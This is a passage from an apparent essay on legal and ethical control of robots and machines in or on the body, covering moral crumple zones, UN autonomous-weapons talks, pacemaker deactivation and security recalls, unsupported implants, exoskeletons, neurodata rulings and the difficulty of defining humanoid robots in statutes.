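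### The supervisor who takes the blame

A company can also satisfy a demand for human control just by listing someone as on duty. That person can become what the anthropologist Elish named a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of her examples is the Air France crash of 2009, in which ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving a confusing situation to pilots who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. Much of the blame fell on the pilots.

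A 2018 accident in Arizona fits her description. An Uber test car in autonomous mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The operator was at fault, but people are also bad at watching a machine that nearly always works.

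If the man with the new hip is injured, the home's records may show that an alert was on the supervisor's screen for four minutes. Under the tracing condition, she would still not have been in control, because she couldn't understand or influence what the robots were doing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the purpose of tracing is to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent an accident, not only to find somebody to blame afterwards. They add that holding people criminally responsible without the relevant knowledge and opportunity would be unfair and might fail in court.

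This is a better defence of the concept than protection for the supervisor, since a company can use the phrase without meeting the conditions. A more practical protection would be to record who decided how many robots she should watch and what that person knew at the time.

### When a person makes things worse

Some machines react so much faster than people that human intervention adds danger. In July 2002, two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. The automatic collision-avoidance system signalled one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, unaware of these signals, told the first crew to descend. They followed his instruction, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

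Whether a human override reduces mistakes depends on how often the robot and its supervisor are wrong. Suppose a robot's automatic reaction is wrong in 1 of every 1,000 emergencies, and a supervisor corrects half of these mistakes but also wrongly cancels 1 in every 200 correct reactions. In 100,000 emergencies, the robot alone would make 100 mistakes. With the supervisor there would be about 550, and she would cause about 500 of them. But if the robot were wrong in 1 of every 20 emergencies, the override would reduce the total from 5,000 to about 2,975. Under these assumptions about the supervisor, the override reduces mistakes only if the robot is wrong more than about 1% of the time. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent figures for humanoids.

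Meaningful human control doesn't require a person to approve every movement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Pilots normally defer to it in a split-second emergency, but they can override it, and there are policies on when they should. A humanoid's balance reflexes could work similarly. People would exercise control beforehand, by testing the reflexes and deciding where the robot could work, and afterwards, by deciding whether to keep using it.

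The Überlingen controller was also working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled some of his equipment. In 2004 a man whose wife and two children had died in the crash killed the controller. Three years later a Swiss court convicted four managers of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide. Under the tracing condition, the court was right to consider the managers' responsibility, since they had allowed one person to do the work of two.

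### Could control wrong the robot?

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in 2015 that an AI with the same psychological and social properties as a human being would deserve the same moral consideration. If such a robot existed, forcing it to obey could amount to servitude, and switching it off permanently might resemble killing it. Asimov's Second Law, which requires a robot to obey orders from any human, would then be very hard to defend.

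There is no accepted evidence that today's humanoids can suffer. A face that shows emotion is not evidence of suffering, because a designer can add one to any machine. Joanna Bryson, who also opposed legal personhood for robots, argued in 2010 that people should avoid building robots to which they would have moral obligations. Her advice would prevent these obligations from arising if engineers could tell which designs would create them.

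Even a robot with moral standing would not have a right to be free of all control. A hospital can suspend a surgeon, and a court can ban a dangerous driver, without denying that either has rights. Pausing a robot with its memory intact is also much less serious than deleting that memory. Moral standing would require people to have good reasons for controlling the robot, and stopping a 90 kg machine from falling on someone would be a good reason.

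### Control in the UN talks on weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

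The main negotiating text, the expert group's draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, no longer uses the phrase "meaningful human control" and refers instead to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States disagree about what this means. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists, among other questions, whether people can exercise such control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. If they can, a commander could satisfy the requirement by choosing the area and the type of target, then leaving the weapon to attack hours later. Otherwise, somebody must be able to intervene closer to the attack.

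Legal scholars disagree on the same point. Some think a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others think proper planning is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a middle position. They argue that control can be distant in time and space, but that following a procedure isn't enough if the commander doesn't really understand what the weapon can and can't do.

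The expert group finished its report in September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, welcomes the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But it also reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening the text. The final version omits references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These are the terms closest to tracking and tracing, so the report affirms human control but leaves out most of the language that could be used to check for it. Russia and the United States also got a requirement for people to review targets chosen by AI removed, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

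States also disagree about whether the words create any new duty. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye stated that "control" and "human judgment" set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. That law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. States that consider this sufficient see little need for a separate rule on control. Supporters of a treaty reply that humanitarian law was written for human decision-makers and is hard to apply to a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict. Some states also have a military motive for resisting a precise definition of control, since it could rule out weapons they are already developing.

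The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed such negotiations. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning on the final night. Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold works for an organisation that wants a treaty, but the Associated Press also reports that states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

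The outcome leaves a treaty possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group can recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. Those states could also negotiate outside the convention. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, reports that governments banned cluster munitions this way in 2008, after failing to agree within the convention. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and the main military powers might stay out.

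Neither route would help the care home much, because the talks concern weapons. They may not even cover an armed police robot. Human Rights Watch notes that the September report narrowed its scope from all international law to humanitarian law, which applies only in armed conflict. For civilian machines, the closest legal equivalent to the tracing condition is the human oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, but it no longer applies directly to most humanoids.

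## What changes when the machine is part of a person's body?

The means of control described so far depend on the machine being a thing. An owner may switch off, sell or scrap a robot, and an authority can order its maker to recall or destroy it; at worst, somebody loses property. The law protects a person's body much more strongly. Nobody may cut into it or restrain it without the person's consent or a strong justification, such as an emergency in which a patient is unconscious. In *Winston v. Lee* (1985), the US Supreme Court refused to let the state operate on a robbery suspect to recover a bullet from his chest, although the bullet might have helped convict him.

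Most German legal scholars hold that a pacemaker is property until a surgeon permanently implants it, after which it is part of the patient's body and nobody can own it separately. A removable device is still property, even if its user can't walk without it. If an airline destroys a powered wheelchair on an international flight, it can usually limit what it pays to the cap for lost luggage, about $2,000, unless the passenger declared a higher value beforehand.

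| Means of control | Separate robot | Machine in or on a body |
|---|---|---|
| Stop switch | Anyone nearby can reasonably press it | Normally for the person, or a doctor at their request |
| Recall | The maker can take the robot back | Taking back an implant requires surgery and consent |
| Software update | The maker can install it overnight | The patient must weigh the risk of a failed update |
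| Speed or force limit | Restricts a product | Restricts what a person can do with their own limb |

### Switching off a heart device

A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. An implanted defibrillator gives a strong shock when the rhythm becomes dangerously fast, and some devices do both. These are the most familiar implanted machines. Surgeons in Germany alone implant about 75,000 new pacemakers a year, according to *Patients' Perspective on Termination of Pacemaker Therapy*.

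Switching off an implanted heart device doesn't require surgery, but a cardiologist must reprogram it with equipment that each manufacturer makes for its own devices. The patient has the right to decide whether to switch it off, but depends on a doctor who is willing to do it and a company that supplies the equipment.

The defibrillator is the easier case. It can give a dying patient painful shocks that no longer do any good, as *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* explains. Switching it off stops the shocks, and the patient later dies of the underlying illness. *The Role of Palliative Care in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* therefore distinguishes switching it off from euthanasia, and cites European guidance that doctors should discuss the option before implanting the device.

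A pacemaker usually causes no pain and doesn't prolong dying, so there is often no reason to switch it off. But some patients depend on it because their own heart produces almost no beats when the pacemaker pauses. *Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy* (Portig, Hofacker and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which this was true of 131 of 802 patients (16%). For these patients, switching it off can cause immediate death or distressing symptoms of heart failure.

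The main argument for allowing doctors to switch off a pacemaker at a patient's request is that a competent patient may refuse any treatment, including a ventilator. The Heart Rhythm Society (2010), an American professional body, took this position and reaffirmed its statement in 2023. Portig and colleagues explain that the statement covers patients who are not terminally ill. European guidance is less clear about pacemakers because the *EHRA Expert Consensus Statement on the management of cardiovascular implantable electronic devices* concentrates on defibrillators.

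*Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum* describes one objection, the "biofixtures" argument. A doctor can't separate an implant from the patient as neatly as she can a ventilator, so switching it off may feel more like stopping an organ than ending a treatment. But treating a pacemaker as part of the body doesn't settle the question, because it strengthens the patient's claim to decide what happens to the device while also making the doctor's act look more like killing. Few people think a doctor may stop a healthy heart on request. The refusal argument avoids this problem because it depends on what the device does for the patient, not on where it is.

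Portig and colleagues surveyed 247 cardiologists in German hospitals. In principle, 84% thought it possible and right to switch off a pacemaker at the patient's request. The survey then described three patients who depended on their pacemakers and understood the consequences. 61% would switch the pacemaker off for an 85-year-old with hours or days to live, 28% for a 60-year-old with cancer and about three months to live, and 14% for a 75-year-old with no serious illness apart from his heart condition. All three patients had the same right to refuse treatment, so the doctors were evidently also considering how close each was to death. Of those who would refuse the 75-year-old's request, 69% said they would feel responsible for his immediate death and 47% feared legal consequences.

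Only one of the 247 objected that a pacemaker is an integral part of the body. Fewer than half of the hospitals replied, so the doctors who answered may be unusually interested in the question. Still, the results suggest that in Germany, where the law on pacemakers remains unsettled, a patient's right to have the device switched off can depend on which doctor he asks.

### A recall without removal

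In August 2017, the pacemakers of 465,000 Americans were recalled because of a security flaw. St. Jude Medical, by then part of Abbott, had made them. According to CISA's *Abbott Laboratories' Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), a US government advisory, a highly skilled attacker within radio range could bypass the check on who was sending commands, then change the pacing or drain the battery by repeatedly waking the device. Nobody had reported harm to a patient.

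A robot's maker might respond to such a flaw by collecting the machines, but FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017) advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution. The recall was a software update that took about three minutes at a clinic, while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. In earlier updates, 0.161% of devices had reloaded the old software and 0.003% had stopped working completely. At those rates, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would have left about 750 with the old software and about 14 not working.

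If total failure were the only risk of updating, and as harmful as an attack, the update would be worthwhile only if the patient's chance of being attacked was above about 1 in 33,000. Nobody knew that chance. A failure is less dangerous in a clinic than in the street, though, and the FDA suggested that patients who depended on their pacemakers have them updated where temporary pacing was available. Even so, a patient could reasonably refuse. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures.

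That would be a poor result for a fleet of robots, but it is easier to defend for pacemakers because the patient who refused the update was the one at risk. Abbott wrote the software, the FDA approved it and a doctor installed it, but the patient could say no. The argument for letting the patient decide would be weaker if a hacker could use the implant to hurt someone else.

In 2018 the FDA also approved an update for the company's defibrillators. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* reports that doctors could disable radio communication on models that couldn't receive the update. EU machinery law requires a warehouse robot that needs a supervisor to stop when it loses contact, but a pacemaker must keep working.

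In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires makers to monitor their devices throughout their working lives. When a maker finds a problem, it must tell the national authority and issue a safety notice. *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators* (Ren, Baruffini and colleagues, 2026) identified 121 separate notices from 20 countries between 2014 and 2024. Electrical and software problems were the most common, and a few notices concerned unauthorised access. Because the planned European database was late, the team had to collect the notices from national websites with an automated tool.

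### When the maker stops supporting an implant

According to Science Friday, Barbara Campbell was changing trains in a New York subway station when she heard three beeps and the Argus II implant in her left eye shut down, ending her artificial vision. She had used it for four years. The Argus II stimulates the retina through 60 electrodes and gives some blind people a crude black-and-white picture, enough to make out the stripes of a crossing.

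Its maker, Second Sight, sold the implant in the United States under an exemption for devices that treat rare conditions. The company had to show safety and a probable benefit, a lower standard than proof that the device worked. *Brain-computer interface commercialization* (Powell and Zhou, 2026) reports that about 350 people worldwide received one. Second Sight began phasing it out in 2019 and paused all technical support in 2020. Some users lost their artificial vision. The company merged with another in 2023, and its successor, Cortigent, is developing an implant for the brain's visual area.

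Strickland and Harris (2022), in *How an investigation gave voice to people whose bionic eye implants*, describe their year-long investigation into what happens when the only company that makes an implant runs out of money. Second Sight, which made the Argus II bionic eye, controlled the specialised parts and technical support. Nobody could lawfully remove the implant from a patient who wanted to keep it, but her right over her own body didn't oblige anyone to repair it.

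Regulators could require a maker to deposit its software and repair instructions with an independent body and set money aside for support. At an assumed $5,000 per patient a year, ten years of support for 350 patients would cost $17.5 million, more than half of the roughly $32 million that the implant earned. Such a rule might therefore keep some devices for rare diseases off the market. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act includes a duty to provide security updates, but that duty doesn't cover medical devices.

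The same problem arises in research. A developer interviewed for *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* recalled the shock and loss of a participant with paralysis in all four limbs who had trained for a long time to use a brain-controlled exoskeleton, then had to give it up when the trial ended. Another developer considered such cases a grey area, since researchers repeatedly warn participants that they may not benefit. Consent makes the end of a trial less unfair, but participants can hardly know beforehand how losing the ability to walk a second time will feel.

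### Powered exoskeletons

An exoskeleton is easier to remove than an implant, but it still moves the wearer's body. ISO's draft standards for balancing robots and other industrial mobile robots do not cover wearable machines. The closest robot standard for non-medical suits is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), which covers personal care robots. Its test methods (ISO, 2020) cover "restraint-type" assistant robots, which are fastened to the wearer. ISO 13482 excludes medical devices, so a suit that helps a paralysed person to walk comes under medical law instead. In the European Union, a motorised suit for warehouse work would normally count as machinery.

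In the warehouse, the worker directs the suit, the maker sets its maximum force, and the employer decides when to use it. The employer can take the suit away from the worker like any other tool, and the maker can recall it. The stop switch is the difficult part, because if the worker is holding a 40 kg box and the suit is carrying 25 kg of it, cutting the power suddenly raises his share from 15 kg to 40 kg. A safer suit would lower the load gradually and have a quick release so that he can get out.

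Force limits also have to work differently for an exoskeleton, because it touches its wearer all the time, whereas the limits for collaborative robots concern contact with a person nearby. An exoskeleton's motor could injure the wearer by, for example, bending a knee too far. Mechanical stops at each joint would prevent this even if the software failed.

For a paralysed user, the suit is closer to a pair of legs. In 2024 Michael Straight, a former jockey in the United States, lost the use of his exoskeleton because of a battery fault in its wrist controller. The maker at first refused to repair the suit because it was more than five years old, but agreed after the case drew publicity. Straight owned the suit and nobody had restricted his use of it, but the company controlled whether he could walk. In 2022 Colorado passed a law requiring makers of powered wheelchairs to supply owners and independent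 repairers with parts and instructions. A similar law for exoskeletons would help people like Straight without making the suit legally part of anyone's body.

### Devices that read the brain

A device that sits outside the body and doesn't move it can raise similar questions. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special legal protection for brain activity and the information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped propose the amendment, then bought an Insight, a consumer headset that records the brain's electrical activity, from the American company Emotiv.

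SCJN's *Rol N° 105.065-2023 GIRARDI/EMOTIV INC* (2025), a summary by Mexico's Supreme Court, describes an August 2023 ruling by Chile's Supreme Court against Emotiv. Girardi used a free licence, which did not let him export his own recordings. Emotiv stored them in its cloud, and he complained that it kept such data for research even after a user closed the account. The Chilean court found that Emotiv had violated his rights to physical and mental integrity and to privacy, and ordered it to delete the data. It also said that the relevant authority should examine such technology before anyone sells it in Chile.

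The health authority examined the headset and concluded in 2024 that it was not a medical device, because Emotiv marketed it for research and personal use. The headset therefore fell outside the authority's ordinary powers. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* reports that a bill with more detailed rules was still before the lower house in April 2026. It also notes an objection that ordinary privacy law could have supported much of the ruling. The objection seems right about the order to delete recordings, but the constitution may add protection where software turns brain signals into a score or profile of the user.

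Girardi could stop the headset by taking it off, but only Emotiv could delete the recordings. If brain signals controlled a powerful machine, the user's control over such data would conflict with the need to investigate accidents. Investigators would want to know whether the user or the software had caused a movement. A recorder like the one proposed for remotely controlled humanoids could show this, but it would have to store brain data. A sensible compromise would be to keep only the decoded command, such as "close hand", for a limited time, although this would not show whether the software had decoded the signal correctly.

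In November 2025, the 194 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation that is the first global standard on neurotechnology. It isn't legally binding, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. It calls for a ban on pressuring people to use neurotechnology. Under the recommendation, use at work should be strictly voluntary, and workers should be able to stop at any time. If a factory asked its crane operators to steer with a neurotechnology headset, these protections would mean little unless those who refused could keep their jobs and use a joystick. Stopping is harder with an implant, since it may require a doctor or another operation.

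### Machines with living tissue

Some laboratory machines contain living cells but are not part of a person's body. In 2022 a Harvard-led team described a small artificial fish that swam using human heart cells. Researchers in Tokyo built a two-legged robot that used cultured muscle to move through water at about 5 mm a minute. In 2025 they built an 18 cm plastic hand whose fingers bent when strands of lab-grown human muscle contracted, though the muscle tired within about ten minutes. Nothing publicly known by late 2026 comes close to a strong, free-standing machine powered by living muscle.

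Living tissue alone doesn't make such a machine a person. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California held that a patient no longer owned cells that his doctors had removed and turned into a commercial product. Laws on consent and research ethics govern how scientists obtain human cells, but a laboratory may still switch off the hand and throw it away. The ability to feel would be a much stronger reason to change a machine's status, and that ability would come from its nervous system or software, whether or not it had muscles.

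### Should the law limit strength or its use?

Most existing devices restore abilities that a person has lost. Commercial powered hands typically grip with a force of about 100 to 150 newtons, while healthy men average over 400. A much stronger artificial arm would still pull on its owner's shoulder and spine, which limits what the owner could lift. Exoskeletons avoid this by transferring the load to the ground. The American company Sarcos developed one meant to let its wearer lift 90 kg repeatedly, but left the hardware business in 2023. Removable suits that add strength therefore exist but are uncommon, and permanently superhuman cyborgs remain speculative.

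Public safety is the best argument for limiting strength itself. People can't remove an implanted arm before entering a building, and others might not notice it until its owner became violent. The law already restricts possession of some weapons, even if nobody has misused them. But an arm is useful for much more than fighting, and laws against assault already apply to people who are naturally strong.

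Equality is a reason both for and against limiting the strength of artificial limbs. If employers preferred workers with strong artificial limbs, others might have to choose between surgery and losing their jobs. UNESCO's recommendation says that rules on neurotechnology for enhancement should not worsen inequality or discrimination, and the same concern applies to strength. But the strongest athletes can lift more than 500 kg from the floor without a licence, and a lower limit that applied only to artificial limbs would restrict disabled people more than anyone else.

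Sports authorities have already had to decide which artificial legs to allow in competition. In 2008 an international sports court let the South African sprinter Oscar Pistorius run on carbon-fibre blades against athletes with natural legs. In 2020 it ruled against the American Blake Leeper, whose blades made him taller than he would probably have been with natural legs. Sports authorities can impose such limits because nobody has to compete, but a state that did the same would be deciding what people may do with their bodies in ordinary life.

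Bodily freedom is a strong reason not to weaken a limb after someone has received it, but a weaker reason to let companies sell any limb they like. Lawmakers could set force limits for implants before surgeons fit them, with exceptions for medical need, and control their use afterwards through criminal and workplace law. They could go further with removable suits by requiring a licence for the strongest models and banning them from crowded places, as they do with vehicles.

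Software complicates this division, because a maker could lower the force limit of an arm that somebody already has. If it did so remotely, the arm might weaken while its owner was carrying a child. It would be safer to update the arm at a clinic with the owner's agreement, as was done with the 2017 pacemakers. If the arm had become a danger to other people, a court could order the change, but it would need evidence about that person and that arm.

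## Why is the concern hard to write into a statute?

A machine that can overpower the people near it should not run unless somebody can stop it. Most people would probably agree with that, and a legislator might write it like this:

> A humanoid robot able to exert more than 150 N or move faster than 1.5 m/s may operate only while a human can stop it.

The clause's numbers look sensible, but it causes problems when applied to particular machines. Holding up a 15 kg load takes about 150 newtons, which is also close to the usual limit for lasting pressure on the chest, and 1.5 m/s is a brisk walking pace.

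### Testing the clause on six machines

The company Humanoid sells its 300 kg wheeled robot as a humanoid, but a court that thought a humanoid must have legs would exclude it. The force limit is also unclear, because the clause doesn't specify which force counts. The robot's rated load is 15 kg, which takes about 147 newtons to lift, just under the limit. But its wheels have to push with 150 newtons to accelerate 300 kg at 0.5 m/s², so its base might pin somebody against a wall even if its arms could not. If the force of a robot's weight on the floor counts, every robot heavier than about 15 kg exceeds the limit even when standing still.

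The speed limit has the same defect, because it could apply to the whole robot or to its fastest part. A toy that swings a 30 cm arm through a quarter turn in about 0.3 seconds moves its hand at 1.5 m/s.

An exoskeleton has powered legs and a roughly human shape, so a prosecutor might call it a humanoid robot. The wearer can presumably stop it, which would satisfy a clause requiring that a person be able to stop the machine. But if a court decided that this person had to be someone other than the wearer, bystanders could be able to turn off the exoskeleton while someone was walking in it.

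Suppose a maker sells a weak humanoid with a top speed of 1.2 m/s, then raises the speed to 2 m/s with an overnight software update. If "able to" refers to the motors, the clause covered the robot from the start, along with many other slow machines whose speed is limited only by software. If it refers to the software, the clause did not apply to the owner's robot until the update.

| Machine | Does the clause cover it? | Result |
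|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot with two strong arms | Unclear | A heavy machine may escape because it has no legs |
| Four-legged robot | No | A fast, heavy machine escapes because of its shape |
| Forklift | No | Little harm, since forklifts have drivers and their own safety rules |
| Person in an exoskeleton | Perhaps | The law may interfere with somebody's own movement |
| Teleoperated humanoid | Yes | An operator abroad with a slow connection may be enough |
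| Humanoid whose update raises its speed | Unclear | The owner may break the law without knowing it |

### A second draft

A better version would drop the word "humanoid", exclude machines that people ride or wear, and require more than a stop button:

> This rule applies to a machine that travels under its own power with nobody aboard or wearing it, and that can push a person with more than 150 N or travel faster than 1.5 m/s on its current software. It may operate within reach of people only if a person can bring it to a safe state within the time and distance on its test certificate, and it reaches that state by itself if it loses a connection it needs for supervision. Anyone who releases software that raises the force or speed it is capable of must first have the machine retested.

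This version covers the wheeled robot and any four-legged robot that is strong or fast enough. It leaves out the forklift with its driver and the worker in an exoskeleton. The teleoperated humanoid needs a safe response to a lost connection, and the maker of the faster humanoid must retest it before releasing the update.

The redraft also applies to machines it was not meant to cover. An empty self-driving taxi meets its conditions, so the redraft would need an exception for road vehicles, and a driverless forklift would come under two sets of rules. In 2024 the Korean institute KAIST presented an exoskeleton that can walk to its user by itself, and the redraft would apply to it until the user put it on.

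A robot that keeps learning at work poses a harder problem, because it might become faster without a software update. The term "safe state" has replaced "stop" but is not much clearer. It depends on a test certificate, and there is no accepted test for whether a humanoid can halt without falling on someone.

### Regulating by shape

The United Kingdom has already tried to regulate dangerous dogs by their shape. After a series of attacks, the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 banned the breeding and sale of dogs "of the type known as the pit bull terrier" and of the Japanese tosa, and restricted who could keep them. The High Court held in 1993 that "type" was broader than "breed", so a dog could count as a pit bull type if it had a substantial number of a pit bull's physical characteristics. The ban therefore covers even a gentle dog with those characteristics, and an owner who is prosecuted has to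 prove that the dog is not of that type.

In England, the rate of hospital admissions for dog bites more than doubled between 1998 and 2018. This doesn't prove the ban failed, since nobody knows how many bites there would have been without it. But breeders and buyers found other large dogs. The American XL bully became popular while the ban was in force, and ministers added it to the ban only at the end of 2023, with a definition that includes a minimum shoulder height.

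Robot makers could avoid a ban based on shape more easily than dog breeders, because an engineer can remove a head or add a third arm in the next model. Such a ban would still have a practical advantage, since a police officer can recognise a shape without a laboratory. The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 also makes it an offence for a dog of any type to be dangerously out of control. That offence is the better model for strong robots, although it mostly applies after the dog has frightened or hurt someone.

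ISO had to make a similar choice. Carole Franklin of the trade body A3 told ZDNet Korea that the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid was, because designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels. ISO therefore based its planned safety standard on the hazard of a robot falling over when its power fails. The project's title first referred to "actively controlled stability" and now refers to "dynamically stable" robots. This hazard is easier to test than resemblance to a person, but the category leaves out a 300 kg wheeled robot that stays upright with its motors off, even though it can crush somebody when its motors are on.

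### Defining a robot by what it does

The European Parliament tried a definition by function in its resolution of February 2017, the one that raised the idea of electronic persons. It asked the Commission to propose common definitions based on five characteristics of a smart robot:

- it gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its surroundings, and analyses those data
- it learns from experience and interaction (an optional criterion)
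- it has at least a minor physical support
- it adapts its behaviour to its surroundings
- it is not alive in the biological sense

A robot vacuum cleaner arguably meets all the compulsory criteria, while a humanoid might not, however strong it is, if a remote operator controls its every arm movement. Even the seemingly clear condition about life could cause disputes over laboratory robots that move with cultured muscle. The list omits force, weight and speed because Parliament was mainly worried about who would pay when a machine's behaviour was hard to predict.

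In July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises devices that emit radio signals, adopted a functional definition of "advanced robotic devices" when it stopped authorising new foreign-made models on security grounds. According to the German broadcaster DW, the category covers mobile robots over 2 kg that use sensors, a network connection and software to navigate and avoid obstacles by themselves. CAICT's *United States* (2026), a summary by a Chinese state research institute, explains that the category includes humanoids and four-legged robots, but a device must meet all of the listed conditions.

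Unitree accepted in its share prospectus that the definition covers three of its humanoids and three of its four-legged robots, according to United Daily News' *美國禁止進口人形機器人*. The definition may also cover much weaker machines. An industry insider told the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026) that leading brands of robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers meet it too. There is some reason to include them, since a connected vacuum cleaner can map a home as well as a humanoid can, but a rule against physical danger would need a different definition.

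### China's numbers for legged robots

China's commerce ministry and customs administration chose measurable limits. IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026) reprints the notice, under which exporters need a licence for certain legged robots from 29 December 2026. It defines a legged robot as a mobile robot that uses one or more legs to move. A robot needs a licence if it reaches any one of these limits:

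| Characteristic | Robots on feet | Robots with wheeled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at rated load, with battery | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Weight without battery | 65 kg | 65 kg |
| Stable operation in heat or cold | 55°C or above, −30°C or below | The same |
| Communication | Radio set or satellite | The same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Maximum range | 15 km | 25 km |
| Longest jump | 60 cm | 100 cm |
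| Highest climb | 30 cm | 80 cm |

The notice then excludes robots with one or two legs, unless they can be joined to form a controlled robot. This exclusion is odd if the limits are seen as a measure of danger. The winner of the Beijing half-marathon averaged about 25 km/h over 21 km. It is exempt because it has two legs, but a four-legged robot with the same performance would exceed both the speed and range limits.

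Journalists disagreed about what the notice meant. AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* reported that finished two-legged humanoids appeared to be broadly exempt because they had limited military uses. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report, described the same notice as a curb on advanced humanoids, including two-legged ones. AP's reading better fits the wording about finished robots.

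The Bloomberg account has some basis, though. CNA's *China imposes export controls on certain robots, Unitree shares plunge* reports that the controls on specialised software and technology apply to all types of legged robots. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026) lists four categories of software and ten of technology, including dexterous hands and motion control. A company may therefore be able to ship a two-legged robot without a licence but need one to send a foreign partner the software that makes it walk. The notice does not address whether software already installed in an exempt robot, or a later update sent to it abroad, needs its own licence.

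Whether a robot exceeds a numerical limit also depends on how it is tested. The notice doesn't specify the surface or the software version for a speed test, and a robot that runs at 19 km/h on carpet might reach 21 km/h on a track. Exporters of robots close to a limit must therefore declare the exact figures, and customs can hold the goods while it questions them. A review of 201 Chinese customs cases about other controlled goods, published by Mondaq, found that some violations occurred because the exporter's measurements differed from those of the customs laboratory. Nearly 70% of the fines were below 50,000 yuan (about $7,000), since most cases involved mistakes rather than smuggling.

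### Four definitions and their purposes

The definitions from Europe, the United States, China and ISO give quite different answers for the same machines.

| Definition | Two-legged humanoid | 300 kg wheeled humanoid | Fast four-legged robot | Robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 2017 | Yes, if autonomous | Yes, if autonomous | Yes, if autonomous | Arguably |
| FCC, new foreign-made models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
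| China's export limits on finished robots | Usually not | No | Yes | No |
| ISO's planned standard, in workplaces | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Each of these answers is defensible because each body had a different aim: compensation, security from spying and hacking, keeping military technology in the country, or preventing falls in factories. Neither the FCC's definition nor China's would suit a law meant to protect people from strong machines, because the FCC's covers vacuum cleaners and China's leaves out most humanoids.

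The trial clause's choice of quantities is also a problem. A 30 kg robot moving at 1.6 m/s exceeds the speed limit with 38 joules of energy, while a 300 kg robot moving at 1.4 m/s stays under it with 294 joules, nearly eight times as much. An energy limit would treat them more sensibly, and European drone rules already use one. A drone can qualify for one of the lightest classes if it would transfer less than 80 joules to a person's head in a crash, or if it weighs less than 900 g.

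A humanoid of average weight, 66 kg, has 80 joules of kinetic energy when moving at about 1.6 m/s, and the 300 kg robot has the same energy at 0.7 m/s. But a drone is mainly dangerous when it hits someone from the air, whereas a humanoid can also squeeze, trap or fall on them. A 66 kg robot releases about 520 joules when it falls, even from a standstill. A useful law would need separate limits for moving, pressing and falling, and the pressing limit would have to depend on the body part and the contact area.

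### What is new about robots?

Robots are hard to define in law partly because people disagree about why they deserve special treatment at all. Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, defines a robot as an artificial system that senses, processes and acts on the world to at least some degree. A laptop with a camera falls short because it doesn't physically act, and a remote-controlled car with a camera falls short because its driver does the processing. Calo treats each ability as a matter of degree, which describes the technology well but gives a court no obvious place to draw a line.

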